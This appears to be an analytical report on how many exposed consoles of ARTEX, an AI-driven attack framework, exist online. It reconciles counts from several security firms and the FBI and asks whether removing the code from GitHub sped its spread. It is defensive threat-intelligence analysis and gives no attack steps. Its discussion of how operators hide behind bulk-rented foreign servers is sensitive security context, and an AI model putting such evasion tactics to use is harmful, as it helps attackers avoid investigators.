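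Nobody has published a measured share of the consoles that belong to researchers and testers, so "many" could mean a fifth of them or most of them. If researchers and testers had 30 per cent of the 8,427 addresses, about 5,900 would remain, but if they had 70 per cent, only about 2,500 would. This makes the number of attackers more uncertain than double counting does. The remainder would also include hobbyists who installed ARTEX out of curiosity, as well as attackers.

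Stone-Gross and colleagues could remove researchers from their count fairly easily. They looked for identifiers from standard virtual machines (simulated computers that researchers often use to study malicious software safely) and for requests that a real Torpig infection would never send. They found only 114 researchers' machines, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The share for ARTEX is bound to be far higher, because people install ARTEX deliberately, whereas almost nobody but a researcher would choose to infect a computer with Torpig. The same test wouldn't work for ARTEX, because most rented servers are virtual machines, whoever rents them.

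Other software on the same server is another possible clue to who runs a console. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that at least a tenth of the exposed installations were in use alongside other malicious tools. Some of these may belong to red teams, which imitate attackers and use many of the same tools, so a tenth can't be taken as the minimum share run by attackers. The other nine tenths aren't necessarily harmless, since an attacker may keep the remaining tools on a different server.

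The share of researchers may also differ between the cumulative count of 8,427 and the final week's 4,200. A journalist or security analyst who installs ARTEX for an afternoon and then deletes it adds as much to the cumulative count as an intruder who uses one server for three months. Such brief trials would make up a larger share of the cumulative count than of the final week's. A company that keeps a console running to test its own defences every week would be in both. A survey of who runs ARTEX would need to state which group it had sampled.

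## How the number compares with other counts

Several other organisations published counts of ARTEX consoles in November, all far below 8,427. Censys scanned on 3 and 4 November and found 1,465 hosts with an exposed console, just over a sixth of Intezer's total. In the table, the Censys and Hunt.io figures come from Alum, and the Intezer figures come from The Hacker News.

| Counted by | Date of data | Data source | Fingerprint | Unit | Result |
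|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 3–4 November | Its own scans | Page title and Next.js assets | Hosts online | 1,465 |
| Censys, without two uniform blocks | 3–4 November | Its own scans | Page title and Next.js assets | Distinct-looking deployments | About 815 |
| Hunt.io | November | Its own database | Page title | Consoles | About 1,300 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | Not given in its summary | Not given in its summary | Systems that had hosted ARTEX | 2,557 |
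| Check Point | Published 5 November | Not given in its summary | Not given in its summary | Live, public instances | 1,608 |
| FBI | Early November | Other researchers | None of its own | Exposed console instances | More than 1,600 |
| Intezer | 1 June–24 November | Validin's crawl | Icon | Addresses seen at any time | 8,427 |
| Intezer | Week to 24 November | Validin's crawl | Icon | Addresses seen that week | About 4,200 |

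News reports gave several more figures based on the single Censys scan. TechRadar rounds 1,465 to about 1,500 and calls them all malicious, but later in the same article says some are not. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 012*, notes that SecurityWeek also gave roughly 1,500. TechCrunch's "more than 800" probably refers to the 815. Someone collecting press figures could easily mistake these for the results of separate surveys that agree.

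### Date and method of counting

Most of the difference between the Censys and Intezer counts comes from what each company counted and when. Intezer's 8,427 is a cumulative total for almost six months, whereas Censys counted consoles online over two days. By the estimate in the previous section, about 3,500 of Intezer's consoles were online when its data ended on 24 November.

Censys scanned on 4 November, almost three weeks before that, while the number was still rising. If the number online rose at a constant rate from the removal on 8 October to 3,500 on 24 November, it was between 2,000 and 2,400 when Censys scanned. The low figure assumes that none of the 831 earlier consoles were still running on 8 October, and the high figure that all were.

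| | Consoles | Factor from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses seen from 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 | |
| Estimated online on 24 November | 3,500 | 2.4 times fewer |
| Estimated online on 4 November | 2,200 | 1.6 times fewer |
| Found by Censys on 3–4 November | 1,465 | 1.5 times fewer |

Matching the dates and methods therefore reduces the gap from a factor of almost six to about one and a half. The remaining gap may be somewhat larger, because the straight-line estimate for early November is probably too low. The number online tends to climb fastest at the start, when most consoles are new and few have had time to disappear. If 3,000 were online on 4 November, Censys found about half of them.

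### Fingerprint, coverage and duplicates

Renamed consoles may explain part of the remaining gap, since Intezer's icon search can find them but Censys's title search can miss them. AntiFox, a Chinese-language testing platform that the security company Arctic Wolf described in November, may be one example if its developers kept the icon. According to Reed, the news site BleepingComputer calls AntiFox a fork of ARTEX.

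Renaming could explain the whole factor of 1.5 only if a third of all consoles had titles that didn't match Censys's search. That seems high for early November, when the English translation was less than a month old and probably still had ARTEX in its title. Some of the gap could also come from overcounting by Intezer, if its single condition included unrelated pages or poorly made decoys that Censys's two conditions excluded.

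Differences in which ports the crawlers check can't alone explain a factor of 1.5. About three quarters of the consoles in Intezer's data used the default port, so the full count would be only about 1.33 times that of a crawler that checked no other port. Censys checks more than one port, though it could also have missed servers that block its scanners.

Hunt.io's title search found only about 11 per cent fewer consoles than Censys did, which suggests that coverage matters less than the choice of fingerprint. Hunt.io also found 1,303 hosts by its own malware classification tag. This may add little confirmation of the title search, because Hunt.io may assign the tag based on the title, which would make the two searches nearly the same.

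Removing duplicates does not explain any of the gap between 1,465 and Intezer's numbers. Censys excluded the two uniform blocks only from its lower figure of 815, and a console that changes address every few weeks would rarely appear twice in a two-day scan.

### Check Point's total for early November

Check Point's figure of 2,557 is cumulative, like Intezer's, so it is best compared with Intezer's running total at the time, which can be roughly estimated from the weekly rates. At 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week, between 3,600 and 5,200 appeared in the four weeks from 8 October to 5 November. Adding the 831 from before the removal gives a total of about 4,400 to 6,000 on 5 November.

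The final count narrows that range, putting Intezer's total on 5 November between 4,900 and 6,000, roughly twice Check Point's. Only 19 days of data remained after that date, and at 1,300 a week they could have added at most about 3,530 consoles, so at least 4,900 of the 8,427 must already have been in the data.

But Check Point published on 5 November, so its researchers must have collected the data earlier. With ARTEX spreading so quickly, even a short delay makes a large difference to the count.

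| If Check Point's data ended on | Intezer's total by then | Compared with 2,557 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 4,900–6,000 | 1.9–2.3 times |
| 29 October | 3,600–4,700 | 1.4–1.9 times |
| 22 October | 2,600–3,400 | 1.0–1.3 times |

A two-week delay would remove most of the gap, and two weeks is a normal time to analyse data and write a report. That delay would also fit Check Point's count of live consoles. The same straight line gives 1,000 to 1,600 consoles online in Intezer's data on 22 October, and Check Point reported 1,608. If there was such a delay, Check Point found more live consoles in late October than Censys found in early November, when there should have been more to find, so its search must have been broader than Censys's.

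If Check Point's data ran up to publication, a difference of some 2,300 to 3,400 addresses needs another explanation. A later start date wouldn't explain all of it, since Intezer had only 831 addresses from before October 8. Check Point may have used a narrower fingerprint, or crawled less often and missed consoles that lasted a day or two. It also counted "systems", and if it merged addresses it recognised as belonging to the same machine, that would legitimately lower its total.

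The published totals can't separate these causes, but the address lists could. If most of the addresses that only Intezer found had unfamiliar titles, the likely cause would be the fingerprint; if most lasted less than two days, it would be the crawling schedule.

### The source of the FBI's figure

The FBI's alert attributes its count of "over 1,600" exposed consoles to "researchers" and adds a footnote. Reed reports that the FBI cites Censys for the number, but says that the newsletter's author had not read Censys's report. That report gives 1,465, which is below the FBI's figure.

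The FBI's number almost exactly matches Check Point's count of 1,608 live, publicly accessible instances. The FBI's warning in the same sentence about consoles hidden behind firewalls is closer to Censys's explanation. According to TechRadar, Censys said that a console doesn't need public access, so overall deployment is "likely higher". The FBI may have combined Check Point's number with Censys's explanation under one footnote.

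Alternatively, someone may have repeated the Censys search a few days later. In Intezer's data, the number online was growing by an estimated 57 to 74 a day. If Censys was finding about two thirds of the consoles, its count would have passed 1,600 by 7 or 8 November, still early in the month. Check Point seems the likelier source because the match is so close and this explanation doesn't require another search. Either way, the FBI was repeating somebody else's figure, so its alert doesn't add an independent count.

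### The two blocks of identical servers

Of the 1,465 hosts Censys found, 493 had addresses belonging to PEG Tech and 157 to Yancy Limited, according to Alum. Censys does not say that either company runs the consoles. The PEG Tech hosts were in 13 networks of 256 addresses each and had the same layout of open ports. The Yancy Limited hosts shared a template that included a mail server and CyberPanel, a program for managing websites on a rented server.

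Censys's researchers attribute the uniformity to a template and think somebody is buying servers in bulk and installing ARTEX on each one. That would be cheap and easy, and it explains the uniformity well.

Another possibility is that a reseller rents out servers with ARTEX already installed, to as many as 650 customers. It seems unlikely that hundreds of people rented plain servers from the same reseller and each decided to install ARTEX, unless the reseller has an enormous number of customers. More likely, the reseller's server template included ARTEX, or one person installed it across the whole block.

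The Yancy Limited template slightly supports the reseller explanation. ARTEX does not need a mail server or a website manager, so the template probably began as an ordinary web-hosting package. But a bulk buyer might have just added ARTEX to the package the hosting company supplied.

Decoys are a third possibility. The PEG Tech hosts don't fit the pattern of network equipment that sends the same reply from every address it covers, because only 15 per cent of the 3,328 addresses in their 13 networks had a console. Deliberate decoys could occupy any share of the addresses, but putting 493 identical ones so close together would be odd, because an attacker who recognised one could dismiss the rest.

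The dates when the consoles appeared would help distinguish a bulk buyer from a reseller. If most of the 493 came online within a few hours and later vanished together, one person was probably controlling them. If they belonged to a reseller's separate customers, they would appear and disappear at different times over several weeks. Validin's records may already contain those dates, at least for the consoles its crawler visited often enough.

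Subtracting the two blocks from 1,465 leaves 815. Poireault fairly describes these as "hundreds of seemingly distinct deployments". TechRadar goes too far in calling them "approximately 815 unique installations", because each server in the two blocks presumably has its own working copy of ARTEX and is an installation too.

Intezer's total may contain similar blocks, and no published version of the 8,427 merges them. In Censys's data the two blocks made up 44 per cent of the hosts. If uniform blocks made up the same share of Intezer's addresses, merging them would reduce 8,427 to about 4,700. If the blocks never grew beyond the 650 hosts that Censys saw, and there were no others, the total would be about 7,800. The same two assumptions would reduce the final week's 4,200 addresses to about 2,300 and 3,550 respectively.

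Whether the true figure is closer to 4,700 or 7,800 depends partly on how often the block owners replaced their servers. If they kept the same machines for weeks, the blocks would make up a smaller share of a six-month total than of a two-day scan, because short-lived consoles elsewhere would keep adding addresses. If they replaced servers every few days, the share could exceed 44 per cent, and the merged total could fall below 4,700.

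Merging identical servers makes sense for estimating how many people use ARTEX, but a hosting company that has to investigate complaints needs to count all 493 separately.

### ARTEX and similar frameworks

Intezer's researchers applied the same icon method to other AI attack frameworks over the same period. The Hacker News reports that ARTEX was by far the most widely deployed, although it is the newest. The article lists PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and HexStrike AI as similar frameworks. Because Intezer used one method and one crawler for every framework, this comparison avoids several of the problems that complicate comparing Intezer's count with Censys's.

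The Hacker News warns that the totals for PentAGI and Cairn are too low because both were online before 1 June. The crawl data for the period would include a PentAGI console that started in April and was still running in June, but not one that disappeared in May. ARTEX came out in July, so the researchers' data cover its whole public life, but they cover only the later part of PentAGI's and Cairn's. The ranking is therefore more reliable as a measure of use since June than of how many people have ever installed each program.

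A cumulative count includes brief trials, so the ranking also favours a program that has recently become famous over an older framework with a stable group of regular users. Comparing how many of each were online on a single day would reduce this effect.

The 1,465 ARTEX hosts in Censys's data are about twice the roughly 700 PentAGI instances that Cisco Talos reported from a Censys search. Excluding the two uniform blocks would reduce the ARTEX count to 815, though PentAGI's total might also include such blocks, which nobody has looked for. The searches may have been run on different days, and the gap may well have widened later in November as ARTEX continued to spread.

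Default settings can also affect the ranking. Some server programs accept connections from the whole internet as soon as they start, while others accept them only from the same machine until the operator changes a setting. Two frameworks with equal numbers of users could therefore have very different numbers of exposed consoles.

The totals for the different frameworks also cannot be added together to give the number of servers running AI attack tools, because a server with two of these programs would be counted twice. Besides the 70 ARTEX hosts that also had CyberStrikeAI, Poireault reports overlaps with PentAGI, HexStrike AI and RedAmon, another AI testing tool.

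Something similar has since happened to CyberStrikeAI. The security company ThreatBook discontinued it after attackers abused it, and independent forks remain accessible, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Weekly counts of new CyberStrikeAI consoles before and after that decision would give a second case to compare with the surge in ARTEX consoles after 8 October.

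## Whether the removal from GitHub caused the growth

In August, fewer than 10 new ARTEX consoles a week appeared in the crawl data. After the developer removed the project from GitHub on 8 October, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week. The Hacker News writes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened".

The removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading. Of the 8,427 addresses, 7,596 first appeared afterwards, and no plausible amount of double counting or false matching would change that conclusion. The article's wording suggests a stronger claim, that the removal sped up the spread. The same figures would also fit a removal that made no difference, if about as many consoles would have appeared with the code still on GitHub, or one that slowed the spread, if there would otherwise have been, say, 15,000 new consoles.

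Choosing between these explanations requires estimating how many consoles would have been exposed without the removal, and the trend before 8 October is the natural starting point.

### The trend before the removal

A comparison between August and late October skips September, when ARTEX was already spreading fast. Before the removal, the crawler had found consoles at 831 addresses. August accounts for at most about 40 of them, and June and July for very few, because the developer only released ARTEX in July. That leaves about 790 for the 37 days from 1 September to 7 October, or roughly 150 a week, which is at least fifteen times the August rate.

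The Hacker News gives ranges rather than weekly figures, and very different patterns can produce an average of 150 new consoles a week. Each pattern in the table starts from about 9 new consoles a week at the end of August and adds up to about 790 by 7 October.

| Pattern from 1 September to 7 October | New consoles a week just before the removal | Increase needed to reach 900–1,300 |
|---|---|---|
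| An immediate jump to 150 a week, then no change | 150 | 6 to 9 times |
| The same number added each week | 290 | 3 to 4.5 times |
| The same percentage added each week | 650 | 1.4 to 2 times |

If the weekly figure grew by a steady percentage, it would have had to multiply by about 2.2 every week. At that rate, it would have passed 900 about three days after 8 October and 1,300 about three days after that, whatever the developer did. New software often spreads this way at first because each group of users recommends it to a larger one.

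If ARTEX did grow like this, the growth later stopped. The number of new consoles stayed between 900 and 1,300 a week until the data ended. Growth at the earlier pace could not have lasted with or without the removal, because it would have meant nearly 150,000 new consoles a week by 24 November. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the removal slowed the program down.

The estimate for September could also be misleading if Censys's two blocks of identical servers, about 650 hosts in total, all came online that month. They would then make up most of the 790, everybody else would have been adding only about 26 consoles a week, and the increase in October would look far more abrupt. A later start is more likely, because Censys saw the blocks in early November and most consoles don't last a month.

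China's National Day holiday, which takes up the first week of October, may also have exaggerated the jump. Most ARTEX consoles have a Chinese interface, and if people put off installing the program until they were back at work, part of the increase after 8 October was a return to normal. The holiday could distort one or two weeks of the count, but it can't explain seven weeks of growth.

Validin may also have started checking port 8787 more often once ARTEX was in the news. More frequent checks would catch more of the short-lived consoles, so the count could rise even if no more people were using ARTEX. Nobody has reported such a change. There is also some separate evidence of real growth. According to The Hacker News, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had "almost doubled" since October. That figure isn't specific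 to ARTEX, so it supports the direction of Intezer's trend but is little help in estimating its size.

### Events around 8 October

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out on 7 October. By mid-morning local time on 8 October, The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) and AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) had reported the story to general readers. The developer withdrew ARTEX that day and mentioned recent misuse, so CrowdStrike's report may well have prompted the decision.

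This makes it very hard to attribute the growth to the removal. The report that may have led the developer to withdraw ARTEX also made a large audience aware that the program existed and that someone had used it successfully against banks. New consoles would probably have appeared even if the code had stayed on GitHub.

The Hacker News wrongly says that security companies had tied ARTEX to state-aligned intrusions by 8 October. Poireault reports that CrowdStrike had tied it to an unknown attacker, whom the company considered financially motivated. The link to a state came on 21 October, with Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The confusion probably arose because the intrusions began earlier. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, says the group had been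 breaching organisations since September. Microsoft's report can't have prompted the removal, because the public didn't learn of the link to a state until thirteen days afterwards.

The published totals suggest that Microsoft's report did not start the surge in new consoles. The data cover 47 days after the removal. If 1,300 new consoles had appeared in every week of that period, the total would have been about 8,730, only about 1,130 more than the actual 7,596, so any slow period at the start must have been short. If new consoles continued at 150 a week and then jumped straight to 1,300, the jump came within about 7 days of the removal. If they were already appearing at 650 a week, it came within about 12 days, by 20 October. If any later week fell below 1,300, the jump came even earlier.

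The other well-known publications came out after Microsoft's, so they can't have started the surge either. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against ARTEX and similar tools, appeared on 30 October. India's computer emergency response team issued a warning on 4 November, and Censys and Check Point published their counts on 5 November. The FBI issued its alert on 13 November, and Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 16 November.

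These reports may have kept the surge going. From 21 October, a prominent organisation published something about ARTEX at least every nine days or so, and each report could have led people who had missed the earlier ones to install it. Some of them were surely defenders who installed it because they had just read a warning about it. Steady publicity would explain a sustained run of new consoles better than a single event on 8 October, which would more naturally produce a peak followed by a decline.

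But the number of people trying ARTEX for the first time could have been falling by November, even though the weekly count of new addresses was level. The more consoles are online, the more of them will move to another server in a given week. If 3,000 were online in November and a tenth moved each week, 300 of each week's "new" consoles would be old installations at new addresses.

### How a removal could slow or speed the spread

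When an owner deletes a public project, GitHub makes one of the public forks the new parent and attaches the others to it. If the owner makes the project private instead, the forks separate from it and stay public. Forks also preserve much of the project's version history.

The original project page does disappear, along with its stars, its discussions and any ready-to-run files the developer had attached, none of which forks inherit. Someone who first heard of ARTEX on 9 October therefore had to find a copy, decide whether to trust it, and perhaps compile the program, which must have put some people off.

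An attempt to suppress something can draw attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house. People had downloaded the picture six times before the lawsuit, and more than 420,000 visited the website in the following month. There was no other reason for that sudden interest, but ARTEX was already in the news because of the bank attacks, which were the subject of the 8 October coverage, not the missing code. Cox focused on the removal and the remaining copies but published on 23 November, more than a month after the surge began. Chinese-language forums may have discussed the removal sooner, but nobody has shown that this brought in many users.

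Fear of losing access could also have contributed to the growth, since people may rush to copy a project they expect to vanish. But that would mainly produce forks and downloads, because saving a copy doesn't require starting a server, and Intezer counted only running consoles.

Of the possible effects of the removal, the English translation is the most likely, since it appeared the same day. Somebody may have published it to replace the original, but they could also have been reacting to CrowdStrike's report or already working on a translation. The translation accounts for too few consoles to explain the surge. The Hacker News reported that 19 per cent of the consoles with a readable title had an English interface, which would be about 1,600 consoles if the same share applied to all 8,427. Even if all of those appeared after the removal and would not otherwise have existed, about 6,000 others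 appeared in the same period, or almost 900 a week.

The removal probably made little difference to the number of consoles. The number was already growing steeply, the publicity began the day before the removal, and most of the new consoles didn't run the translation. The published figures don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, because nobody knows how fast ARTEX was growing in the first week of October.

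### Forks and stars as evidence of interest

Besides its 6,900 forks, the translation had nearly 18,500 stars by 24 November. The original had gathered an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars in ten weeks, so the translation collected about nine to twelve times as many in less than seven. Part of the difference comes from the removal itself, because people who would have starred the original could only star its successors. The many developers who can't read Chinese could also use the translation. Neither reason seems enough to explain a ninefold difference, and the rest is probably due to publicity.

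The timing of the forks also suggests that publicity caused the growth. On 20 November the translation gained a new fork about every two minutes, or about 720 a day, compared with an average of about 147 a day since 8 October. The removal does not easily explain a peak that came six weeks after it but only a week after the FBI's alert.

Over the whole period, the translation also had more than four forks for every exposed English-language console. At 720 a day, forks would total about 5,000 a week, while roughly 170 to 250 new English-language consoles were appearing each week. Many people fork a project just to keep a copy or look at the code later, and programs can create forks and stars automatically. Some installations may be behind firewalls. Conversely, anyone can download and install ARTEX without forking it.

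Comparing ARTEX with CyberStrikeAI also suggests that stars are an unreliable measure of current use. An archived page from 10 October showed CyberStrikeAI with more than 7,400 stars, roughly four times as many as the original ARTEX had, but Intezer found far more ARTEX consoles than CyberStrikeAI consoles. Stars accumulate over a project's whole life unless users withdraw them, so an older project can have many stars and relatively few current users.

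### Why the copies stay online

Cox asked several of the people still distributing ARTEX on GitHub why they do it and what they think of requests to take it down. One headline quotes a refusal, "I'm not going to remove the repository", and the other quotes the argument that the code is "already copied everywhere".

That argument is reasonable for someone with an obscure copy, since deleting one of thousands of forks will hardly inconvenience an attacker. It is less convincing for the owner of a copy with 18,500 stars, because newcomers are likely to find that one first. And if every distributor reasons that their own copy makes no difference, all the copies stay up. Removing the most popular ones together wouldn't keep a determined attacker from finding the program, but someone with a passing interest might give up.

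GitHub's rules largely favour the distributors. A policy it adopted in June 2021 explicitly permits dual-use security tools, which are useful to both defenders and attackers, and GitHub said it would assume that people publish them with good intentions. The policy followed an outcry that March, when GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Some researchers suspected that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was protecting its own product.

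The policy forbids people to use GitHub in direct support of an attack, for example by storing malware there for infected computers to download. If attackers abuse a dual-use project very widely in this way, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and it treats full removal as a last resort. ARTEX fits this exception poorly because an operator downloads the program once and runs it on a separate server, and the victim's computer never needs to contact GitHub. People were still forking the translation in late November, so GitHub evidently hadn't removed it by then, a month after Microsoft's own researchers had described a state-aligned group using ARTEX.

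Even a stricter policy might not remove every copy. Van der Sar's *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns* reports that the French rightsholder group ALPA cited a Paris court order to get GitHub to remove 38 forks of the code behind Movix, an illegal film-streaming site, in a single week. Several earlier removals had preceded this one, yet a fresh copy stayed online, with recent updates linked to a user whom ALPA had repeatedly asked GitHub to ban. ARTEX's developer removed only one project and had no court order against anyone else's, so it is not surprising that the forks survived. However, the Movix case doesn't show whether the removals reduced the number of people running the code.

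### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

China-based ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September and discontinued the open-source version about two months later. The Hacker News reported the decision on 30 November. ThreatBook said it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites, and told users to question the safety of any forks that appeared elsewhere. The project had more than 1,300 forks before its removal.

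The circumstances closely resemble those of ARTEX, but ThreatBook is a company with customers and a reputation to protect. Professional testers may therefore take its warning about the forks more seriously, though attackers are unlikely to worry much about it.

CyberStrikeAI could provide a better test of a removal's effect, because the publicity and the withdrawal were further apart. The security company Kaspersky had described attacks with CyberStrikeAI earlier in November, and Italian and Swiss agencies issued warnings about it and similar tools in the week before The Hacker News's report. New CyberStrikeAI consoles should have increased after this publicity but before the withdrawal if publicity drives installations, or after the withdrawal if a removal drives them. The test would be imperfect because the agencies' warnings came only about a week before the news of the withdrawal, and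 interest in a warning can last longer than that.

Intezer's published data end on 24 November, so they can provide a baseline for CyberStrikeAI but probably don't cover the period after the withdrawal. Researchers could extend the search by a few weeks using the same icon and crawler.

### Data that would settle the question

A daily count of new ARTEX consoles from 1 September to 31 October would help most. If the number was already close to 900 a week on 6 October, neither CrowdStrike's report nor the removal is needed to explain what followed. If it was flat at about 150 a week until 7 October and then rose sharply, something that happened that week caused the rise. Even with daily figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of a report on 7 October from that of a removal on 8 October, because people may take several days to act on either. Researchers should also merge the two uniform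 blocks in this count, so that one bulk buyer can't create an apparent trend.

The other frameworks can serve as a comparison, since nobody withdrew them in October. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that new PentAGI consoles tripled between September and late October while new ARTEX consoles quadrupled. Growing interest in AI attack tools would explain most of the increase, and only a further factor of about 1.3 would be specific to ARTEX. Intezer has the data to calculate the real numbers, but the comparison wouldn't separate the effect of the removal from that of the publicity about the bank attacks.

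To separate those two, researchers would need to know how people found the program. GitHub shows project owners how many people visited and copied their code each day, and which websites the visitors came from. If most visitors to the translation came from news articles about attacks, publicity was probably the main cause. If they came from the original's old address or from discussions of its disappearance, the removal mattered more. GitHub shows only the last 14 days of these figures, so the numbers for early October are available only if an owner or GitHub saved them.

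Researchers could also identify which version each console runs. Next.js gives many of its script files names that change when a developer alters and rebuilds the site, so they may be able to tell from the stored pages whether a console came from the original code, the translation or another fork. Versions published after 8 October could be a result of the removal. People could have installed the original code even if the removal had not happened, although news of it might have prompted some to install a copy they already had.

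## What a server shows about its operator: place, language and other software

A researcher who finds an exposed console can also see the server's network, the language of the page title, and often the other programs running on the same machine. All three are evidence about the operator, but weaker than press coverage tends to assume.

### Where the servers are

Five regional registries distribute internet addresses in blocks and publish the name of the organisation that holds each block. Hosting companies and internet providers also have network numbers, which they use to announce the blocks they carry to other networks. A researcher can look up a server's address in these public records to find the company whose network it is on. The result is fairly reliable, because traffic has to pass through the announcing network to reach the server. However, hosting companies often let resellers rent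 out their servers, so the operator may have paid a reseller instead.

The country is harder to establish. A registry record gives the country of the organisation, but its data centres may be elsewhere. Companies that sell location databases therefore add other evidence, such as the locations that networks publish for their own addresses and the time a server takes to reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal from a machine in Los Angeles gets to a server and back within two milliseconds, the server can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the server is far away, because a busy network can delay it.

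Even when a server's country is identified correctly, its operator may be elsewhere. Anyone can rent a server in Los Angeles through a website, pay in cryptocurrency and control it from another continent. An ARTEX operator in China has a particular reason to rent a server abroad, because it can usually connect directly to American AI models. Official use of those models is restricted in mainland China, as 장 (2026) explains in *클로드·GPT 몰래 쓰다 털릴라"…中, AI 우회접속 시장 경고*.

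Oasis Security, a South Korean company that tracks attackers' servers, counted 359 addresses with signs of ARTEX between 23 September and 3 October, just before the developer withdrew the project. 방 (2026), in *신한 공격 추정 AI 해킹도구 아르텍스, 한국서 4개 발견*, reports where they were:

| Location of the server | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 236 | 65.7% |
| China | 53 | 14.8% |
| Hong Kong | 39 | 10.9% |
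| Singapore | 12 | 3.3% |
| Japan | 5 | 1.4% |
| South Korea | 4 | 1.1% |
| Eight other countries and regions | 10 | 2.8% |

방 warns against taking these as the operators' locations, which would make ARTEX look like a mainly American tool. PEG Tech's network alone had 196 of the 359 addresses, or 54.6 per cent. If all 196 were in the United States, only 40 of the other 163 addresses were there, compared with 53 in China and 39 in Hong Kong. The American lead could therefore come entirely from one hosting company, and perhaps from one bulk customer.

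PEG Tech also held the larger of the two uniform blocks in Censys's data a month later. At least some of that block was therefore probably online before the removal, earlier than the Censys scan alone indicated. If Intezer's data include all 196 addresses, those addresses make up about a quarter of the roughly 790 consoles that first appeared between 1 September and 7 October.

By early November, according to Alum's figures, 493 of Censys's 1,465 hosts, about 34 per cent, were on PEG Tech's network. That was about two and a half times as many as in the Oasis count, while the number on all other networks had grown sixfold, from 163 to 972. The companies may have used different fingerprints, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But a difference this large suggests that ARTEX was spreading well beyond PEG Tech, where it had first been concentrated.

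Neither breakdown can be applied to the 8,427 consoles, because Oasis's addresses equal about 4 per cent of that total and date from before nine tenths of the consoles appeared. The Hacker News gives no countries or hosting companies for Intezer's count, and Check Point's published totals don't divide its 2,557 systems by place either. No public source therefore shows where the 8,427 consoles are, although Intezer could find out quickly by looking up its addresses in a location database.

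A server in mainland China is somewhat better evidence of where its operator is than a server in the United States. Oasis found many of the addresses on a network belonging to Tencent, one of China's largest cloud companies. Chinese cloud companies have to check their customers' identities, which makes their servers a poor choice for a foreigner who wants to stay anonymous. An intruder could still use a stolen account or break into somebody else's server.

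A server's location is useful to investigators even when the operator is elsewhere, because it determines which company can look up the customer's payment records and which country's courts can order that company to hand them over.

### The language of the console

Among exposed consoles with a readable title, 80 per cent had a Chinese interface, 19 per cent an English one and about 1 per cent a Korean one. 방 quotes one title that combines "ARTEX" with the Chinese for "autonomous penetration testing console". The title is part of the web pages built into the program, so a crawler receives the same one whoever installed it. As The Hacker News points out, the percentages therefore describe the language of the build, which may not be the operator's.

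Suppose a Russian speaker installed ARTEX in September. They would probably have used the Chinese original, because the English translation didn't appear on GitHub until 8 October. Their browser could translate the menus, and most language models accept instructions in Russian. The crawler would record a Chinese console. If the same person had waited until 20 October and installed the English translation, the crawler would have recorded an English console, and its title would not distinguish it from one run by a hired tester in Ohio.

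AhnLab, a South Korean security company, had identified at least 50 copies and variants of ARTEX by 21 October, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장*. They included versions in Japanese, Russian and French. A console with a Russian title would be fairly good evidence that its operator reads Russian, because few other people would choose that version. But such consoles must be rare if the published split covers every language, because rounding leaves room for at most about 1.5 per cent of the 8,427 addresses, or some 126, in languages other than Chinese, English and Korean.

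The number of versions in a language is a poor guide to the number of consoles. Five of the variants that AhnLab found, about a tenth, were in Korean, but only about 1% of consoles had a Korean interface. Some Korean consoles may also be hard to recognize from their titles. 최 describes ScopeWeaver as a Korean version, and a title with only that name could easily be mistaken for English.

For the 831 consoles from before the removal, a Chinese title is very weak evidence of the operator's location or language, because most people had no convenient alternative. Soongsil University's AI safety research centre in South Korea, for example, used ARTEX to reproduce an attack on a simulated target and published the experiment on 6 October, two days before the English translation appeared. *아르텍스 '해킹' 가상실험 해보니..."명령 한줄로 6분만에 개인정보 100건 탈취* (방, 2026) describes the result. If the centre ran the original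 build on a server that a crawler could reach, it added one to the count of consoles with Chinese titles.

The title is more informative after 8 October, because operators could then choose an English version, which had thousands of stars. If the 80 per cent applies to all 8,427 addresses, about 6,740 had a Chinese interface. Even if those included all 831 early consoles, about 5,910 of the 7,596 later ones were Chinese, or 78 per cent. Most operators of the later consoles therefore probably read Chinese.

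The estimated share of later consoles run by people who read Chinese depends on how often other people chose a Chinese build. If 95 per cent of Chinese readers and 20 per cent of other people chose one, Chinese readers would have run about 77 per cent of the later consoles. If 40 per cent of other people did, perhaps because they followed older instructions, the figure would be about 69 per cent. The assumed rates are invented, but Chinese readers are a clear majority in both cases.

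That majority is of consoles, however. The majority of operators could be smaller, because one customer with hundreds of identical servers can shift the language split as easily as the country table. Uniform blocks made up 44 per cent of Censys's hosts. If they made up the same share of the later consoles, and every server in them had a Chinese title, only about 60 per cent of the remaining consoles would have Chinese titles.

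Somebody who reads Chinese also may not be in China, since the language has readers in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and many other places. Reading Chinese is even weaker evidence of a connection with the Chinese state. The title is best used as one clue about how a particular operator obtained the program.

### Other software on the same machine

A scanner can identify other programs on a host in the same way as it identifies ARTEX. Poireault reports what Censys found on its 1,465 hosts:

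| Found on the same host | Hosts | Share of 1,465 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one other program that Censys classes as a threat | 155 | 10.6% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 70 | 4.8% |
| Gateway or resale software for language models | 43 | 2.9% |
| An open directory containing attack tools | 32 | 2.2% |

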